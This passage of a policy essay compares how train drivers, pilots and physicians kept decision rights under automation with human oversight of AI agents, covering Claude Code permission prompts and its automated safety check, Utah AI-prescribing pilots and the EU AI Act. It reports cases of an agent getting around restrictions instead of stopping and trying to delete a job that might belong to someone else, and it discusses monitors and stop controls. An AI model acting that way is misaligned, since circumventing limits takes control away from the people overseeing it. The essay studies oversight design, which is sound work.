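Driverless metros offer a check from outside the nine cases, though a weaker one than a forecast because the main results are already known. Train drivers have less authority to lose than captains or surgeons, since signals and control centres determine when they may proceed. But drivers do make safety decisions, and they have strong unions.

RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, defines the four grades of automation that the industry uses in *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026).

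1. The driver drives, with technical controls.
2. The train accelerates and brakes by itself. The driver works the doors, authorises departure, watches the track and handles anything unexpected.
3. An attendant who is not a driver travels on board and handles the doors and emergencies.
4. Nobody works on board, and a control centre supervises the trains.

By 1979, 90% of the Paris metro network had automatic driving with staff on board. Drivers kept their jobs and their remaining decisions for decades after machines had taken over most of the driving. Line 14 opened without drivers in 1998. RATP then converted line 1 to driverless operation in 2012 and line 4 in 2023, while both stayed open to passengers.

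Performance and separability would have predicted the conversions. Line 14 had been running for six years when the authorities approved the line 1 project in 2004. It had been running for 13 when line 1's first driverless trains carried passengers on 3 November 2011 (Île-de-France Mobilités, *L'opération d'automatisation de la ligne 1*, 2012). The task was already separable because a metro tunnel is closed to other traffic, and builders made it more so by putting doors along the edge of every platform, so that nobody had to watch for people falling onto the track.

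Recovery was also simpler than in the air, because a train can stop and an aircraft in flight cannot. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a presentation by the line's operator, explains that the system applies the emergency brakes when it meets a situation it does not recognise. If control centre staff are in doubt, they cut the power, which also stops the trains.

Stopping a train can also be dangerous, because passengers may then have to walk out through a tunnel. *Etude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques*, by STRMTG, the French state body that oversees metro safety, reports that mass evacuations are becoming more common, with some involving several thousand people. It lists incidents between 2016 and 2023 on lines 1, 4 and 14 and on the RER A. These incidents show why somebody still has to be able to reach stranded passengers. They don't show that trains without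 staff strand passengers more often, since the RER A is a suburban line with drivers.

The same two explanations don't account for the lines that still have drivers. RATP expects to be running ten Paris lines at the second grade in 2035, although by then it will have had nearly four decades of experience without drivers. The most likely reason is cost. Converting line 4 cost about €480 million, according to RATP (2024), and the regional transport authority paid all of it. An operator that had to pay for the work itself might have kept its drivers for longer. Line 13 is the next to be converted. Its drivers still handle doors, departures and safety, and Siemens Mobility (2025), the supplier of the new system, expects the first driverless trains there from late 2032.

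### The terms drivers obtained

RATP negotiated three agreements and two amendments with its staff to convert line 1 without disrupting service. It moved the drivers to other lines as the driverless trains arrived. By February 2012, 95% of those still driving on line 1 had only recently qualified. The company also created new jobs, including 42 operations supervisors, who needed 144 days of training if they were new to the grade and 111 if they were experienced. These details come from management, and the unions' account of the negotiations may differ.

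The drivers of line 1 stayed employed but no longer worked on the trains, and their union lost some of its power. During the pension strikes of December 2019, lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the network closed or ran only at rush hour. Opposition had shaped the terms of the first conversion, but each conversion leaves the drivers with less bargaining power for the next.

Unions elsewhere have held on to staff for longer. In 2005 New York's transit authority tried running L line trains with a driver but no conductor while it was equipping the line for automatic control. The union won at arbitration under its contract, and the conductors came back. In England, the Southern rail company began transferring control of the doors from guards to drivers in 2016, which led to long strikes. The drivers' union, ASLEF, settled in November 2017 for a 28.5% pay rise over five years and a second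 trained person on the trains concerned in all but exceptional circumstances. Drivers took over the guards' decision about the doors, much as pilots took over part of the flight engineer's work.

On London's Victoria line, trains have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but a driver still sits at the front. The unions have threatened to strike over any attempt to change that. Much of the Underground also has narrow old tunnels and no platform doors, and an internal estimate leaked in 2020 put the cost of going driverless at about £7 billion. Union opposition and cost are both reasons to keep the drivers, so we can't tell from London which matters more.

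## What does this suggest for human decision rights over AI agents?

Captains, surgeons and train drivers were already making their own decisions when the machines arrived, but people who use AI agents usually start with whatever decisions the software leaves them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself. A decision right over an agent is an assigned power to approve, refuse or stop a given kind of action. The agent's maker usually sets these rights first, through the default settings, and users then adjust them.

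### Who decides now

Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent whose maker, the AI company Anthropic, has published figures on how people supervise it. When users approve its actions by hand, permission works like this:

1. The agent reads and searches files without asking.
2. Before it changes a file or runs a command, it shows the user the action and waits.
3. The user approves or refuses, and can tell the program not to ask about that kind of command again.
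4. The user can also write standing permissions in a settings file. A narrow one might cover a tool that tidies code, while a broad one covers any command at all.
5. A separate setting turns off every prompt.

When an agent asks a person to approve a single action, it is working at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts only if the person approves. A standing permission moves that kind of action to level 7 or higher, where the machine acts without asking first.

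Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written a standing permission for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Most commands are harmless, so people could approve nearly all of them and still be checking carefully. Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people guarding a real project might do better.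 But the decline during a session is what one would expect from Bainbridge's account of monitoring.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to stop approving each step and start watching for trouble instead. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Among people who had used the agent at least 750 times, the share was over 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. These people also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. However, the agent asked about every action by default at the time. Part of the change may therefore just be users adjusting the product to their taste, according to a passage of the study reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who distrusted the agent may also have given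 up before their 750th session.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave most of these approvals to a machine. New sessions on its individual and team plans now start in "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks risky actions before they happen. Edits inside the user's project go ahead unchecked, because the user can undo them. The model checks commands and anything that reaches outside the project. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to requiring the user's approval. Many users had been approving actions in name only, and the new default openly transfers those approvals to the machine.

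Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, another large developer, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't show how much each person contributed, or whether they could have spotted a serious mistake.

### Acne treatment in Utah

Licensing law protects doctors' right to prescribe, so a state has to waive part of it before an AI agent can prescribe. Utah has an office that grants such waivers for limited trials. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments through an app, in a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027. The app serves adults whose acne is not severe. It uses photographs of the face and other clinical data to choose from treatments approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills.

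ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physicians' review recedes:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

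The physician's power changes most between the first two stages. A physician who approves each prescription can prevent a bad one, but one who reviews prescriptions daily can only correct it after the patient has received it. In the third stage, no physician will look at most prescriptions. The arrangement then resembles nurse prescribing under a protocol written in advance.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that rate holds, clinicians might disagree with up to 20 of the 500 patients' prescriptions in the second stage. A day's delay in correcting an acne cream prescription will rarely matter much, so acne is a sensible place to try the method. The method would be harder to justify for a drug that can do lasting harm in a day.

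The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The state also says it does not endorse the product. The waiver cannot cover federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe.

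### The rules on offer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general law on human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
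- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it;
- stop the system and bring it to a safe state.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles come close to legally requiring effective authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and does not generally require a person to approve each action. It also doesn't apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

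Microsoft's approach is to make rules for the AI itself. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal describes in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027. An obedient model would make any stop button more useful, but it would not help a person who doesn't know when to press it.

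A company could comply with both sets of rules and still choose badly which decisions to leave to people. The experience of the older professions is more useful for that choice.

### Six lessons from the professions

#### Name a few reserved decisions

The law protects a captain's decisions about danger and leaves the choice of cargo to the owners. Companies could divide an agent's work in the same way, instead of asking a person about every action. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it does not prove that they caught more errors, because some probably just wanted to revise a plan.

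One engineer in Anthropic's promotional article *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once without prompts, but checks work that affects other teams, such as comments on their code, item by item. There is good reason to reserve a decision for a human when the action affects other people, is hard to undo, or would make the agent harder to check later.

The list should describe effects rather than particular commands, because an ordinary instruction can have a drastic result. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A rule about deleting other people's work would cover this whichever command the agent used.

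#### Give the holder time, information and a working stop

If harm could occur before the person with a reserved decision has understood the situation, the company needs an automatic response and should say so, as ICAO did with collision avoidance.

A reviewer's information should not come only from the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that the agent can't use them to win approval. When its engineers put back the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the check did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. People may need more explanation than software does, but physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues were also easier to mislead when the AI supplied sources for a wrong answer. A reviewer should therefore see the change itself, along with test results from a system that the agent cannot edit.

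People must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. For a software agent, that could mean a separate console where someone can cancel its passwords and access keys. Designers also need to decide what state the work should be left in, as they must for a crewless ship that loses its data link.

*Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* argues that methods for checking AI systems are more developed than methods for checking that people can still decide. It proposes an index of human authority that includes how clear decisions are and whether people can sustain the mental effort. The argument is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and offers no data on whether the index predicts failures.

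#### Release authority in stages

Two-pilot jets earned their safety record over millions of flights before the task force of 1981 examined it. Agents can build up a record much faster, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as good enough. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Utah Department of Commerce lists the pass marks:

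| Stage | Physician's review | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards | More than 99% |
| Later requests | Monthly random samples | Continued monthly reporting |

Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. At any stage, a patient goes to a human if they ask to or if they show signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect.

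Agreement is an imperfect measure, because a physician who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it. The rate also depends on how agreement is counted. Doctronic, which renews a wider range of medicines in Utah, reported on its first five months in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, which would fall well short of Legion's pass mark. The company also reported a figure of 97%, but this counted a case as a success if either of two physicians approved it.

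Small trials also reveal little about rare disasters. Even if Legion's first 1,250 requests produced no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, at 95% confidence. A physician who checks a random tenth of prescriptions will also miss, on average, nine in ten of the dangerous ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to such pilots because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That objection is strong for rare, serious errors, so the cases that always go to a human matter more than the samples.

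Authority should also be able to move back to people. The health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval and nobody examines the new version as closely. Boeing similarly increased how far MCAS could move the tail before the 737 MAX entered service. Nolla's agreement requires every party to sign any change to the approved proposal. A new version of the underlying AI model should also return to an earlier stage, even if the written protocol stays the same.

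#### Settle in advance who prevails

When the Überlingen collision happened, international rules could still be read two ways on whom a pilot should obey. The same question comes up with AI agents whenever a user wants something that an automated check forbids. In Claude Code's auto mode, the check should never approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. A user who insists must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which leaves the final decision with the user and requires a deliberate step that shows who made it.

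Many conflicts come from vague instructions. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had let through and found that the check had usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Written rules about which actions need explicit consent would settle more of these cases than better interpretation of the conversation.

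For most office software, a sensible rule is that anyone's "stop" overrides anyone else's "go". Tasks that are dangerous to stop halfway, as flying an aircraft or changing a large database can be, need their own procedure.

#### Involve the people who hold the right

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the Doctronic pilot programme only after the system was live. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called prescription refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and asked the state to suspend the programme (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

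The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every refill and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. Nolla later worked with the board before its own launch, so although the complaint didn't stop any of these systems, it may have changed how the state introduces them.

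The board had an interest in keeping refills for its own professions. Its members also knew things an AI company might overlook, such as how a patient can stay on an unsuitable drug for years because each renewal looks routine. Captains' organisations played a similar part when they helped draft the rules for autonomous ships. In a software company, the equivalent group is the engineers who have to repair the system at night when an agent breaks it.

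#### Watch the plan

A flow manager who sends too many aircraft into a sector makes the controller's later decisions harder without taking any of them away. An agent's early choices can do the same to the person overseeing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees first carry out tasks specified by others, then receive goals and design their own approach, and finally choose which problems are worth working on. The company uses this progression to judge how far Claude has come.

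As an agent takes on more decisions, each request for approval covers a smaller share of what it has decided. Suppose it converts customer records to a new format on Monday because that makes its plan easier. On Friday it asks an engineer to approve a new program that reads only this format. The engineer can refuse, but the old program no longer works with the converted records. The engineer would have had a real choice if the agent had presented two or three plans on Monday and listed the options each would close off.

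### An agent that changes live software

Imagine an online shop that lets an agent maintain its payment page. Payments have become slow, and the agent's job is to find out why and fix it. Here is one way for the shop to divide the decisions:

| Decision | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, write a fix and test it on a copy | Agent | Agent continues |
| Choose between possible plans | Engineer on duty | Agent waits |
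| Release a reversible fix to 1% of customers | Engineer at first, agent once it has a good record | No release in the first stage |
| Extend the fix to everyone | Engineer on duty | It stays at 1% |
| Delete or restructure customer records | Two engineers, who judge separately and must both agree | Nothing happens |
| Change what customers pay | Finance manager | Nothing happens |
| Change the agent's permissions, its logs or the automatic checks | Security team | Nothing happens |
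| Undo a release | Any engineer, the agent, or a simple monitor that counts failed payments | Monitor undoes it |

Releasing the fix to a few customers first gives the engineer time to understand a faulty fix before it affects many people. If the shop takes 6,000 payments an hour, a faulty fix that reaches 1% of customers spoils about one payment a minute. If the engineer needs ten minutes to understand the problem, about ten customers will be affected, compared with about 1,000 in a full release. The monitor handles faults that spread too fast for the engineer to understand them in time, and it has to run separately from the agent.

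Suppose the shop lets the agent make small releases by itself after 300 in a row without a serious fault. The true rate of serious faults would then probably be below 1%, which may be acceptable for a change that reaches 1% of customers and that anyone can undo. Those 300 releases don't justify letting the agent delete records, because it has never done that job and nobody could reverse a mistake. When the shop switches to a new AI model, engineers approve the small releases again until the new model has its own track record.

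If an engineer and the agent disagree about whether to stop, the engineer decides. The exception is when the agent is already restructuring customer records, because stopping then could leave half of them unreadable. For that case, the shop writes down beforehand whether the agent should finish the current step or reverse it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not cover a payment page, so the shop would have to adopt such a plan voluntarily. The plan would be stricter than many companies' usual practice, but it fits the advice of Anthropic, which sells agents. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its automated check blocks releases to live systems by default.

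### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer may supervise many agents, while a captain commands one ship. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, an engineer can do 32 in an eight-hour day. Twenty agents making 30 changes each would produce 600 a day, so the engineer could review about 5% of them. Agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas pilots in different cockpits usually fail separately. A company should therefore limit how many agents can perform a reserved action at once, which rules about individual approvals would not do.

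The professions also had decades to adjust. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to jc-aiwiki. Evidence about what an agent can and can't do may be out of date before a one-year trial ends. A list of decisions reserved for humans needs a review date, and each entry needs reasons, so that people can tell when a reason no longer applies.

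Most agent users have no licence and no union or professional body to represent them. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from some 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex work. An unlicensed user can have the formal right to make a decision but lack the knowledge to make it, and has nobody to complain to if an employer takes that right away. Utah overruled its doctors' board even though doctors there were better organised than most agent users are.

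Physical risk to the operator matters less than it might seem. Pilots have a strong reason to stay alert because they share the danger with their passengers. Surgeons and air traffic controllers are not in danger themselves, and their professions rely on training, licensing and the fear of blame. An employer could create some of the same conditions for people who supervise AI agents.

A more troubling difference is that an agent may work around a restriction. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by getting around a restriction instead of stopping. An autopilot does not look for another way to climb after the pilot disconnects it. The older professions therefore offer little guidance on how to keep a machine from tampering with its stop button,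 and computer security is a better source.

In one respect, agents are easier to supervise than aircraft or ships. A company can run an agent on a copy of its software and repeat the same emergency a thousand times without endangering anyone. It can also plant errors to see whether its reviewers notice. A company that does this could learn more in a month about how much authority its supervisors actually have than a shipping line could in years.

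### When human approval does harm

The case against human approval is strongest where a machine has already done better. Anthropic ran its automated check on the dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 while interrupting people hundreds of times for harmless commands.

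Waiting for human approval can also cause harm. Utah officials estimate that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and a patient who runs out of an antidepressant while waiting for a doctor's approval may become ill. If the AI renews such prescriptions as safely as a physician does, the delay puts patients at risk for no benefit. Pilots who follow their own judgement instead of a collision advisory create the same kind of avoidable risk.

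These examples are good reasons to stop asking people about routine actions, but weaker reasons to remove people from rare and serious decisions. The testers were judging one prompt among dozens in a project they didn't care about, and an engineer with four important decisions a day might do much better. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that someone who carefully approves every action by hand might be less safe after switching to the automated check.

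When a machine decides better than a person and its mistakes are easy to undo, a company should openly drop the human approval. Keeping it for show would slow the work and leave an employee to take the blame for decisions they never really made.

Some decision rights don't depend on who decides better. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would help, because it is the patient's body. Similarly, a shop's customers could keep the right to decide whether an agent may use their medical or financial records, however good the agent's judgement becomes.
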